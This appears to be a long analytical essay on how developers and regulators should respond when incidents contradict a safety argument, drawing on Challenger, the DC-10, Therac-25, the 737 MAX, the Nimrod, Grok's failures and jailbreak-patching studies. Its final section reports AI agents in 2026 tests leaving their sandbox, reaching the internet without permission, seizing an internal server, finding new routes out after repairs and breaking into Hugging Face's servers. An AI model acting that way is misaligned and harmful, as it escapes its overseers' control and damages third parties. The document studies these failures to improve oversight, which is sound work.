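Thiokol's engineers at first recommended against launching Challenger with its O-rings colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. NASA managers rejected their reasoning. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, told the Presidential Commission that contractors normally had to show that they were ready to fly, but this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol could not prove this and withdrew its objection. Feynman pointed out that even a correct warning could not have met this standard,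 because five of the joints held on the day of the launch.

One position is that once a credible doubt exists, the developer must show again that the system is safe. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that managing the risks of advanced AI requires more than a lack of clear evidence of danger. The developer has the model, the logs and the money to investigate, while the person who raised the doubt may have only a screenshot. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads to some risks being neglected. They note that calls for better evidence helped delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels.

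Opponents argue that someone must show the doubt is justified before the developer has to restrict anything. Anybody can fake a screenshot, so a competitor could easily keep a useful product offline with fake evidence. A developer also can never prove that no jailbreak exists.

To withdraw approval of an animal drug under US law, the FDA, the US drug regulator, must produce new evidence, but only enough to conclude that the drug "is not shown to be safe", which is easier than proving it dangerous. In October 2000 the FDA proposed to withdraw its approval of enrofloxacin, an antibiotic for poultry. The manufacturer, Bayer, asked for a hearing, and the notice of withdrawal (Federal Register, 2005) appeared almost five years after the proposal. A developer that could leave its product unrestricted during such a dispute would benefit from every delay.

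The standard of proof should depend on the decision. A credible doubt about a safety claim should be enough for a short restriction, because the developer can reverse it. The developer should have to produce new evidence for the claim before lifting the restriction. Permanent withdrawal needs a stronger case, such as proof that the claim is false or repeated failure to find evidence for it.

### Keep the decision away from the launch date

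In July 1985, after finding that a main O-ring had failed to seal on one of Challenger's flights, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it for six launches in a row. The senior officials responsible for the final launch decision did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The night before the last launch, a Thiokol executive asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat".

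The decision to restrict a system should go to a person whose pay and targets do not depend on the release. That person also needs direct access to the logs and the model, because formal independence is not enough. Vaughan found that NASA's internal safety staff depended on the organization they oversaw for money and authority and could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected too rarely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyze their training data.

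Xiyue would also have technical experts establish what happened and how likely it was to recur, and leave accountable public officials to decide what risk to accept. That could work for an inquiry lasting days, but a jailbreak can spread in hours, and outsiders need time to understand an unfamiliar system.

The company can deal with this by making restrictions easier to impose than to lift. Any member of the on-call staff could impose one immediately, but only someone with no stake in the release could lift it. The on-call staff would still need written conditions for imposing a restriction, because OpenAI's responders decided in June 2026 that a suspicious evaluation did not have to stop. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can pause or terminate an activity and who must approve restarting it.

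## Decide whether to patch the failure or reopen the argument

A restriction gives the company time, but it must eventually repair the system and decide whether the safety argument can stay as it is. A patch is enough if the argument already allowed for failures of this kind at the rate they occur, and if the repair removes the whole class of failure, not just the example that staff saw. Otherwise at least one claim is unproven, and the company should reopen the argument.

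Five questions help to decide:

1. Did the argument predict this? Look for a claim that allows for the failure, preferably with a number. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, the answer was no, because none of its release tests had measured sycophancy.
2. Do staff know the cause? They should be able to make the failure come and go by adding and removing the suspected cause. The maker of the Therac-25 radiation machine redesigned a switch that it only suspected, and the machine went on overdosing patients.
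3. Does the repair cover variants? If staff try 60 new versions of an attack and all of them fail, the true success rate is probably below 5 percent.
4. Do other claims share the cause? A filter and a monitor from one supplier may have the same weakness.
5. Has it happened before? A repeat suggests that the last repair was too narrow, unless the argument allows for repeats.

If an answer is unfavorable or unknown, the company reopens the claims it affects and any claims that depend on them. It can leave the rest of the argument as it is.

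### The case for patching

Security engineers assume that every large program contains flaws nobody has found yet. Makers of operating systems release fixes every month, and few customers take each fix as proof that the product is unfit. Customers rely on the maker to fix flaws before many attackers can exploit them.

The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, because nobody knows how to prevent them all. In 2024, outsiders publicly broke one of the best new defenses within hours of its release. A claim that a system has no jailbreaks would probably be false on the first day, but developers could keep a commitment to fix them quickly.

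*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one example. The study used six kinds of attack, one of which hid the request in a cipher. For each kind, a language model made 1,000 attempts to adapt the example to other harmful requests. The best of five methods trained a filter on these imitations and on harmless questions. It cut the success rate of the original attacks more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions, such as Morse code in place of another cipher, more than 15-fold. Refusals of harmless questions hardly rose.

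Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its filters. Training a filter on imitations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11 to 0.53 percent. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need about 130 of them for an even chance of success, up from six. A new filter took 30 to 40 minutes to build and an hour or two to test, though deploying it could take days. It also blocked more harmless material, and the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

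Both experiments begin when the developer already has an example, so they don't measure how long it takes to find one. The attackers also weren't responding to the repair, since Anthropic's later prompts came from people attacking the old filter. Real attackers adapt, and Anthropic reports that government testers built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it was universal. The testers also found a universal jailbreak that disguised the whole exchange, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards because patching that one method would have left the underlying weakness in place.

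### Quick repair as a claim

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes quick repair part of the argument for releasing a model that might help novices build weapons. The report assumes a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that lasts a few days has limited use. Anthropic can often fix a jailbreak in 1 to 10 days, but may need weeks or months if the attack exposes a fundamental weakness. The company expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If something materially weakens the argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer has 30 days to investigate and take corrective action.

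That expectation limits the number of jailbreaks. One day in ten is about 36 days a year, and one in five is 73. If each jailbreak stays open for seven days, the argument can tolerate five to ten a year. If repairs take 20 days, it can tolerate only two or three. A single jailbreak therefore does not defeat the argument, but slow repairs or a rising number of jailbreaks would.

The report treats periods when the filters are down and harmful questions get answers as somewhat worse than periods when a universal jailbreak is available. Such outages are expected to be rare. Switching the filters back on was therefore not enough after contractor platforms had gone eleven months without them.

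Claim 2 of the invented argument allows seven days for each repair but sets no limit on the number of repairs. If a new universal jailbreak appeared every week and staff fixed each one on the seventh day, claim 2 would be true even though the assistant would never be safe.

A limit on the number of jailbreaks requires a rule about which ones count. Anthropic points out that some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehavior while others unlock a wide range of harmful answers. It says developers have no agreed scale of severity, and it has proposed one for discussion. The invented company could simply count jailbreaks that work on at least half of its 20 standard harmful requests.

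Patching a failure quickly is a poor defense against immediate harm. A sexualized picture of a real person does damage as soon as somebody posts it, and a patch the following week does not undo the harm.

### Three failures of Grok

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. It answers users publicly on the social network X, so outsiders can see many of its failures.

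On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorization. It promised to publish the instructions, review future changes and have staff monitor Grok around the clock. An employee had made another unapproved change in February, telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. No regulator is known to have acted on the May incident.

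On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized four days later. It blamed an update, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users, and said it had removed the code responsible. The repair in May targeted unauthorized changes, but xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorized. The new checks may have worked as intended and still missed a harmful change that the company made itself.

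The third failure developed slowly. In May 2025, users were already asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and by late December this had become a trend. A user could reply to a stranger's photo with "put her in a bikini", and Grok would publicly post the altered picture. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives a campaign group's estimate, extrapolated from a sample, of 23,000 or more child sexual abuse images.

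xAI gave no detailed explanation. Reuters' *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026) quotes a post about "lapses in safeguards", but the chatbot wrote it, and a chatbot can make up a plausible cause.

xAI's first repair, on January 9, 2026, limited Grok's image replies on X to paying subscribers, but anyone could still use X's editing button or Grok's own website and app. On January 14, xAI announced that Grok would no longer put real people into revealing clothing on X. Users of Grok's app and website could still make such pictures. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the problem persisted.

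Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and restored access within about three weeks. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened investigations that month. Ofcom's investigation entered its decision phase in October (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026), and the Commission's was still open in December. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had violated privacy law. In July, a British member of Parliament asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's AI companies in November, accusing them of misleading consumers about their safeguards (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026). The courts have not yet ruled on the states'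 allegations.

### What outsiders can infer about Grok

xAI's published safety reasoning changed during these events, but little of the change clearly responds to them. In February 2025, xAI issued a draft framework that applied only to future models. The version that xAI dated August 20, after the Hitler posts, covered two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control.

xAI kept those categories in the version of December 30, when the image trend was already under way. That version describes the company as monitoring Grok's public conversations on X and "rapidly responding" to risks. The first restriction came ten days later. xAI could reply that the statement covered only the risks in its framework, which concentrates on weapons, large-scale violence and cyberattacks. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which would help to explain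 a slow response.

In June 2026, xAI expanded the framework to four categories, none of them about sexual images. A serious incident "may" now lead to new tests, and the company "may" carry out a post-mortem. The framework repeatedly cites the EU's Code of Practice, so the Code is at least as likely as Grok's failures to have prompted these changes.

X publishes separate risk assessments under the EU's Digital Services Act. Vergnolle found that none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that the law required X to include Grok. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission criticizes Meta for a similar lack of change, saying it failed to learn from experience while the risk of scam advertisements stayed largely the same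 over four annual assessments.

The table applies the five questions to what outsiders know.

| Question | South Africa, May 2025 | Hitler posts, July 2025 | Sexualized images, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the published argument predict it? | No. The draft covered only future models. | No, for the same reason. | No. X's reports left Grok out. |
| Is the cause known? | In part. xAI did not say who made the change. | xAI named a cause that outsiders cannot check. | xAI gave no detailed account. |
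| Did the repair cover variants? | Not harmful changes by xAI itself. | Outsiders cannot tell. | No. Other routes stayed open. |
| Do other claims share the cause? | Yes, any claim that relies on the standing instructions. | Yes, the same claims. | Probably, if the safety team was too small. |
| Had it happened before? | Yes, in February 2025. | Yes, if the May failure counts. | Yes, since at least May 2025. |

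Every column has answers that call for reopening the argument. Outsiders still can't conclude that xAI never reopened one, because it may have an internal argument that it doesn't publish. Testers can check the product but not the reasoning behind it. A week after the main repair, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which tested Grok's app, website and X account, rated the overall risk "Unacceptable".

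It is also unclear how many of the images resulted from a failure. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026), the states say that xAI designed part of the product to produce such images. If so, some users did not have to get round any safeguard, and an argument about quick repair would not apply. xAI would have to change what it allows Grok to do.

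### A patch and a reopening at the invented company

In the first event, the monitors flag an account that wrote its questions in Morse code and got two harmful answers. That brings the week's total to five, close to the four that staff expect. Engineers find that the filter's training data contained no Morse code. They retrain the filter and close the gap five days after the attack was first used, and 60 variants of the attack in other codes all fail. The monitors caught the attack, so they don't share the filter's weakness, and nobody has found a similar attack before.

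All five answers are favorable, so a patch is enough. Staff rerun the red team's 2,000 requests because the filter has changed. They also add the event to the year's count, but leave the text of the argument the same.

The second event is the jailbreak from the forum post. Four accounts had used it for 16 days before the post appeared. Engineers block the published version in two days, but nine of 60 variants still work. A second repair, five days after the post, stops them all. By then the method had worked for 21 days, three times as long as claim 2 allows. The monitors had also missed it, and claims 1 and 4 had already lost their support. The company reopens claims 1, 2 and 4, along with the top claim.

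Claim 2 used to read:

> The company finds and closes ways round the safeguards within seven days of their first use.

The proposed new text is:

> The company closes every safeguard bypass within five days of learning of it and within 21 days of its first use. No more than six bypasses come into use in a year.

The new limits match what staff achieved, but one case is weak evidence. The old drills used planted weaknesses that staff could spot easily, so the company needs new drills with methods its monitors have never seen. If the true rate is six a year, the chance of five or more in one quarter is only about 2 percent, so five in a quarter should reopen the claim again, even if staff close each within a day.

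The new text also shows how much harm the argument now allows. Suppose each person makes one harmful request a day, four people use a method for 16 days, and all 100 then use it for five. The safeguards would miss 564 harmful requests, or about 3,400 a year if this happens six times a year. They otherwise miss about 180 a year. Claim 2 may now be true but too weak to support the top claim. If so, the company has to find attacks sooner or keep the assistant from answering questions on the most dangerous subjects.

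### The costs of reopening too often

If a reopening takes three people four weeks, six a year would use up about a year and a half of one person's work. The same people probably run the red team and improve the monitors. Under the company's triggers, an undecided claim also holds back new releases that depend on it, and one of those might be safer than the version in use.

In its 2025 report, Anthropic similarly rejects a reading of its own policy that would require safeguards to be 100 percent effective or to block every unlikely path to harm, because the burden would be disproportionate and could take effort away from reducing other risks. This is reasonable, though Anthropic was interpreting a standard it had written for itself.

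Frequent reopening also gives people a reason to avoid it. Authors may word claims so vaguely that no event can contradict them, and engineers may describe a new attack as a variant of an old one. The company can make this less likely by reopening only the affected claims and by making the five questions quick to answer. It should also read all the year's patches together at its regular reviews, since ten patches to the same filter could each pass the test but together show that the filter is unsound.

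## Learn from disasters that followed an earlier warning

A patch can leave a false claim in place, unnoticed, for years. Before each of the four disasters below, people saw signs of the danger and kept the machine in use. Only the Nimrod had a document called a safety case. For the DC-10, the Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX, one has to reconstruct the argument from what designers and regulators relied on, which is easier with hindsight.

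### The DC-10 cargo door

The rear cargo door of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 airliner opened outward, so the air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against its latches. The designers relied on three safeguards in case somebody didn't close the door properly. If the lock pins had not slid into place behind the latches, the outside handle would not fold flat, a small vent door would stay open and keep the aircraft from pressurizing, and a light would warn the pilots. But a single linkage moved the handle, the vent door and the pins.

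A door had already blown off during certification tests in 1970, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. By May 1972, three airlines had reported failures of the motors that drove the latches. McDonnell Douglas recommended thicker wiring and described the problem as a cause of flight delays. The work was optional, and American Airlines had not yet done it on June 12, when one of its ground staff in Detroit had to force a door handle shut with his knee.

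The door came off at about 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario. The cargo hold lost pressure at once, and the pressurized air in the cabin above pushed the floor down into the hold. The collapsing floor broke or jammed many of the control cables that ran through its beams. The pilots landed the plane, partly by steering with the engines, and 11 of the 67 people on board had minor injuries.

Investigators understood the fault within weeks. *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes tests by the manufacturer in which a force of about 120 pounds on the handle bent the linkage. The handle then folded flat and the vent door closed without the pins in place. The bending could also turn off the warning light, so one hard push could defeat all three safeguards. On July 6, the NTSB recommended making it physically impossible to close the handle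 and vent door unless the pins were in place, and adding vents to the floor so that losing a door would not bring down the aircraft.

FAA staff had begun preparing an airworthiness directive, a mandatory order. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009) reports that the agency's administrator, John Shaffer, stopped it after speaking to the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division. The company would instead issue service bulletins, which airlines did not have to follow. At about the same time, Dan Applegate, an engineering director at the subcontractor Convair, warned in a memo that more doors would open in flight and that aircraft would probably be lost. Convair did not pass the warning on to McDonnell Douglas.

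Shaffer replied to the NTSB on July 7 that airlines were checking the doors every 100 flying hours and would make the first modifications within 300. He added that full venting of the floor might not be feasible. He later argued that a bulletin works as well as a directive, but Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* cites congressional records showing that several aircraft remained unmodified eight months after the bulletin.

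On March 3, 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door about ten minutes after leaving Paris. Its floor was more heavily loaded than the Windsor plane's, and when it collapsed, the pilots had no way to regain control. All 346 people on board died. One of the bulletins called for a plate to prevent anyone from forcing the handle. The manufacturer's records listed the plate as fitted, but investigators found it missing.

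The FAA issued a mandatory order within four days. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974) pointed out that this was the FAA's first mandatory action on the door, and that the order still did not make a false closing impossible. A design that prevented false closings had been available since October 1973, and the FAA soon required it.

In this case the people responsible knew about and understood the danger, but they did not require anyone to remove it. The FAA doubts that a directive in 1972 would have saved the Turkish aircraft, since the records already showed the work as complete. That is a fair objection to blaming everything on the informal agreement, but it applies less to the floor, because adequate vents would have reduced the damage even if someone had closed the door badly.

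### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. An earlier model had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent overdoses. The Therac-25 relied more on software, yet AECL's safety analysis left out programming errors. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) examines six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

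After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a small switch that signaled the position of a turntable in the beam's path to the computer, and modified it that September. AECL then wrote to a hospital that its analysis indicated a safety improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000.

That figure could be true only if almost all of the risk came from the switch. If the switch had caused 99 percent of overdoses and the new one never failed, the machine would be only 100 times safer, because the other 1 percent would still occur. For the machine to be 100,000 times safer, no more than one overdose in 100,000 could have any other cause. AECL had not shown that the switch caused the Hamilton overdose. *The Therac-25 Incidents* suggests that the company may have multiplied the failure probabilities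 of several parts as if they were independent, while ignoring the software.

The claim then made the next overdose harder to recognize. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed unusual reddening of the skin. According to Leveson and Turner, hospital staff considered a machine fault but dismissed it because of the promised improvement. They had also heard, wrongly, that there had been no other incidents.

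Two patients in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses in March and April 1986. After the second, the hospital's physicist and the machine's operator worked out how to reproduce the fault, which occurred when the operator corrected the treatment settings very quickly. AECL now had a software error to fix, but in January 1987 a different one led to another overdose in Yakima, the fourth since AECL had modified the switch.

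In February 1987, AECL announced a plan that included a hardware circuit to stop the beam after a single dangerous pulse. Leveson and Turner describe the circuit as independent protection against many kinds of hardware and software failure. Safety would then depend less on whether the company had found every error in the program.

Part of the failure was that one hospital did not know what had happened at another. But AECL knew about the Hamilton overdose, and connected it to a part it could replace rather than to its assumption that it could leave software errors out of the analysis. In *Medical Devices*, Leveson cautions that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed and checked the software.

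### Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could set it off. Boeing and the FAA relied on the pilots to recognize the problem and switch off the motor that was moving the tail.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after takeoff in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Within days the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond, but it did not mention MCAS. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee examined this omission in its final report.

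In an analysis dated December 3, 2018, the FAA projected as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the fault. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA assumed 99 of every 100 crews would respond successfully within ten seconds.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. An estimate of 15 accidents, with one crew in 100 failing, implies about 1,500 malfunctions. If one crew in ten failed, the same malfunctions would cause 150 accidents.

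There was already some evidence that the assumption was too optimistic. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. If 99 percent of crews cope, the chance that at least one of two crews fails is only about 2 percent. The two flights are weak evidence, because people looked into the earlier one only after the crash, and other crews might have coped without anyone hearing about it. But the House committee also describes a simulator test in which one of Boeing's own test pilots took ten seconds to respond to MCAS and considered the result catastrophic.

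The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In a statement quoted in Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019), the agency said it had used the analysis to validate its decision to warn pilots. Steve Dickson, who later became the FAA's administrator, told Congress that the agency had believed the directive was sufficient, Aerospace America reported. The figure of 15 applied only if nobody acted, and the FAA had warned pilots. But that interim measure depended on pilots responding correctly, and the crash had put in doubt whether they would.

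On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. The crew had switched off the motor, as the directive instructed, but could not move the tail by hand at that speed, and switched the motor back on. Three days after the crash, the FAA did a second risk assessment and grounded the aircraft. The committee wrote, in a report quoted by Good Morning America, that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety". The FAA had little reason to trust the odds it used, though the criticism is harsh given that the agency had measured the risk and issued a warning.

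### Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a British military patrol aircraft with a hot air pipe close to parts of its fuel system. Its safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 to write and cost over £400,000. BAE Systems, which supported the aircraft, wrote the first two phases, and a team at the Ministry of Defence finished the work. The defense company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry into the loss of XV230, found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified, including the danger of fire from the hot pipe. The company did not make clear how much work was unfinished when it handed over the document, and the ministry's team did not read it carefully enough to find out.

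The aircraft in service had provided two kinds of warning. Fuel leaks were common, and maintenance staff had come to accept them as normal in an old fleet. Then, in November 2004, a hot air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, which landed safely. Engineers dealt with the duct, but nobody asked whether escaping hot air might reach leaking fuel. Haddon-Cave thought this incident should have been a wake-up call. The safety case was still unfinished at the time, so taking the incident into account would not have required reopening it.

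On September 2, 2006, XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air. Fuel had probably reached an exposed section of hot pipe. All 14 people on board died.

The incident did not change the safety case because the people who wrote it were documenting a conclusion they already believed. The safety case also did not affect how anyone interpreted the incident, since its entry on the hot pipe contained no proper assessment for an engineer to compare with the burst duct. If the document had claimed "Leaking fuel cannot reach a surface hot enough to ignite it", every leak would have been a reason to check that claim. A passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* calls the safety case "riddled with errors". According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the inquiry's report made 90 recommendations.

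### Noticing, connecting and acting

| Case | Assumption | Warning | Response | Later disaster | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 | Nobody can make an unlocked door look locked. | Windsor, 1972: door lost, floor collapsed | Optional bulletins in place of a mandatory order | Paris, 1974: 346 dead | Acting |
| Therac-25 | Software errors can be left out of the analysis. | Hamilton, 1985: overdose | New switch, without proof that the old one was at fault | Four more overdoses by January 1987 | Connecting |
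| 737 MAX | Pilots will recognize and stop a false MCAS command. | Lion Air, 2018: 189 dead | Instructions to pilots while Boeing rewrote the software | Ethiopian Airlines, 2019: 157 dead | Connecting, then acting |
| Nimrod | The aircraft is safe because it has flown for 30 years. | Fuel leaks; burst duct in 2004 | Separate repairs | XV230, 2006: 14 dead | Connecting |

Airlines, hospitals and air forces recorded the earlier events, and sometimes investigated them thoroughly, so a failure to notice them was not the main problem in any of the four cases. Better monitoring would have helped the hospitals that used the Therac-25, but would have done little for passengers on the DC-10.

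Staff find it hard to notice that they have failed to connect an incident to a claim in the safety argument, because they are busy with a repair and feel that they are dealing with the problem. AECL modified a switch, and the Nimrod's engineers dealt with a duct. The remedy is to trace the incident to a claim before deciding what to fix. For the 737 MAX, this would have led to the claim about pilots. The FAA would then have needed new evidence for that claim, such as simulator trials with ordinary airline crews, before relying on a directive that depended on it.

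A failure to act needs a different remedy, since more analysis would have told the FAA little it did not already know about the DC-10's door. A default action would have helped, such as having the directive take effect automatically after 30 days unless Shaffer gave written reasons for cancelling it. He could still have made his agreement with the manufacturer, but he would have had to explain why optional bulletins were enough. NASA's repeated waivers before Challenger show that even a formal constraint fails if one person can quietly set it aside.

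People can also act on one part of a lesson and miss another. In 1975, the FAA ordered stronger or better-vented floors in all wide-body airliners then in service, including Boeing, Lockheed and Airbus models. But it did not review the cargo doors of other aircraft until 1989, after a Boeing 747 lost a door near Honolulu, killing nine passengers. A door on another 747 had opened in 1987, and the NTSB criticized Boeing and the FAA for responding too slowly.

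### A prompt grounding

The DC-10's history also includes a faster response. On May 25, 1979, the left engine of American Airlines flight 191 and the pylon attaching it to the wing tore away during takeoff from Chicago. The crash killed all 271 people on board and two on the ground (NTSB 1979). Inspectors soon found damaged pylons on other DC-10s. On June 6, under pressure from a passengers' group that had gone to court, the FAA suspended the aircraft's certificate, which grounded U.S. DC-10s for more than five weeks.

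By then investigators had traced the damage to a maintenance shortcut in which mechanics removed the engine and pylon as one unit. The FAA lifted the suspension after setting new rules for inspection and maintenance. It had treated the safety of the whole fleet as unproven until somebody could explain the failure and check for it. The pilots' union demanded that the FAA re-examine the entire aircraft.

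The DC-10 grounding is a less reassuring example than it seems, because the warning was itself a disaster. The Windsor accident had revealed an equally dangerous fault in 1972, but everyone survived. The aircraft also had a bad reputation by 1979. The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10* (2019) counts three earlier fatal accidents, including Paris. The FAA may have acted faster because of the number of deaths and the publicity, neither of which is a good measure of how strongly an event contradicts a safety argument.

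### Why these cases cannot give a rate

All four cases are on the list because a disaster followed the warning. When people heed a warning, there is usually no disaster and no famous inquiry. In 2003, for example, the FAA ordered new insulation blankets for certain Boeing 767s because the existing ones could block the floor vents if a cargo hold lost pressure. The order affected about 739 aircraft worldwide. The FAA's account mentions no earlier 767 crash from this cause, and few people outside aviation have heard of the order.

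The number of disasters therefore reveals little about how often people ignore warnings. Suppose organizations receive $N$ serious warnings, ignore a share $w$ of them, and a share $q$ of the ignored warnings end in disaster. Leaving aside disasters that happen despite a proper response, the number of disasters is

$$D = Nwq$$

If 1,000 warnings were given and ten disasters followed, people might have ignored 10 percent of the warnings, with one in ten of those followed by disaster. Or they might have ignored half of the warnings, with one in 50 of those followed by disaster. Either way, someone who studied only the ten disasters would find an ignored warning in every one.

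Hindsight bias also makes old warnings look clearer than they were. To judge a warning fairly, investigators need to know how many similar reports were not followed by an accident. By this standard, the Windsor incident was clearly a warning, because it revealed the whole sequence of failures that later destroyed the Turkish aircraft. A single fuel leak on a Nimrod was not, because many leaks had occurred without a fire.

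An estimate has to start from the warnings. *The Great DC-10 Mystery* reports that in 1974 the NTSB said only about half of the design changes it recommended ever became airworthiness directives. Some manufacturers and airlines made changes voluntarily, and the FAA may have had good reasons to reject some proposals, so the industry did not necessarily ignore the other half. The figure is also half a century old.

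Without waiting for a disaster, the invented chat company could estimate how often it wrongly dismisses a warning. Each year, someone who had no part in the original decisions could re-examine 50 events chosen at random from those that staff closed without changing the safety argument. If five of the 50 should have led to a review, the company is wrongly closing about 10 percent of all such events, with a plausible range of 3 to 22 percent.

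## Compare the AI incidents of 2026 with the warnings that came first

Three times between late May and early July 2026, OpenAI's staff saw signs that AI models were getting past the limits set for them in training and testing. Each time, the work continued or soon resumed. The repair that followed these warnings was incomplete, as it was with the DC-10's door. On July 11, models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

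### From the first sighting to the break-in

The models were working as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. During the break-in, they were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were meant to work separately, with no internet access.

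OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first signs to training runs in May. On May 12, an agent left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file. Such notes grew into an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

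On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents overloaded the server, and it went down. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They blocked the routes they knew about, rebuilt the server and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. According to the technical report OpenAI published with its main account, three early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt server failed, but agents succeeded on July 8.

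Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether its own data was affected. On July 19, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led staff there to the agents. The staff connected the agents to the break-in on July 20 and told Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21.

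On August 26, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its main account, given the same day, used "should" instead of "could". By writing "should", OpenAI admitted a mistake rather than only a missed opportunity.

Two OpenAI employees had also emailed a warning to top executives months before the break-in, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). They were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a passage quoted by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman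 said that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, according to a Chinese summary of the article by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

OpenAI's own account supports the employees on the main point. The company had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but they did not run on these tests.

### The assumptions that the signals contradicted

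| Signal | Assumption it contradicted | Did the response deal with the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' emails, months before | Staff would notice if a model misbehaved during a test. | No, according to the employees. |
| Sighting in late May | Agents cannot reach the internet or contact agents on other tasks. | No. Agents used the same server in June's tests. |
| Alert on June 27 | Staff will stop a test if agents go beyond its limits. | No. The run continued. |
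| Outage on July 4 | The internal server cannot become a way out. | In part. Staff closed the known routes, and agents found another. |
| Hugging Face's disclosure on July 16 | Tests affect only OpenAI's own systems. | Not at first. OpenAI asked only about its own data. |

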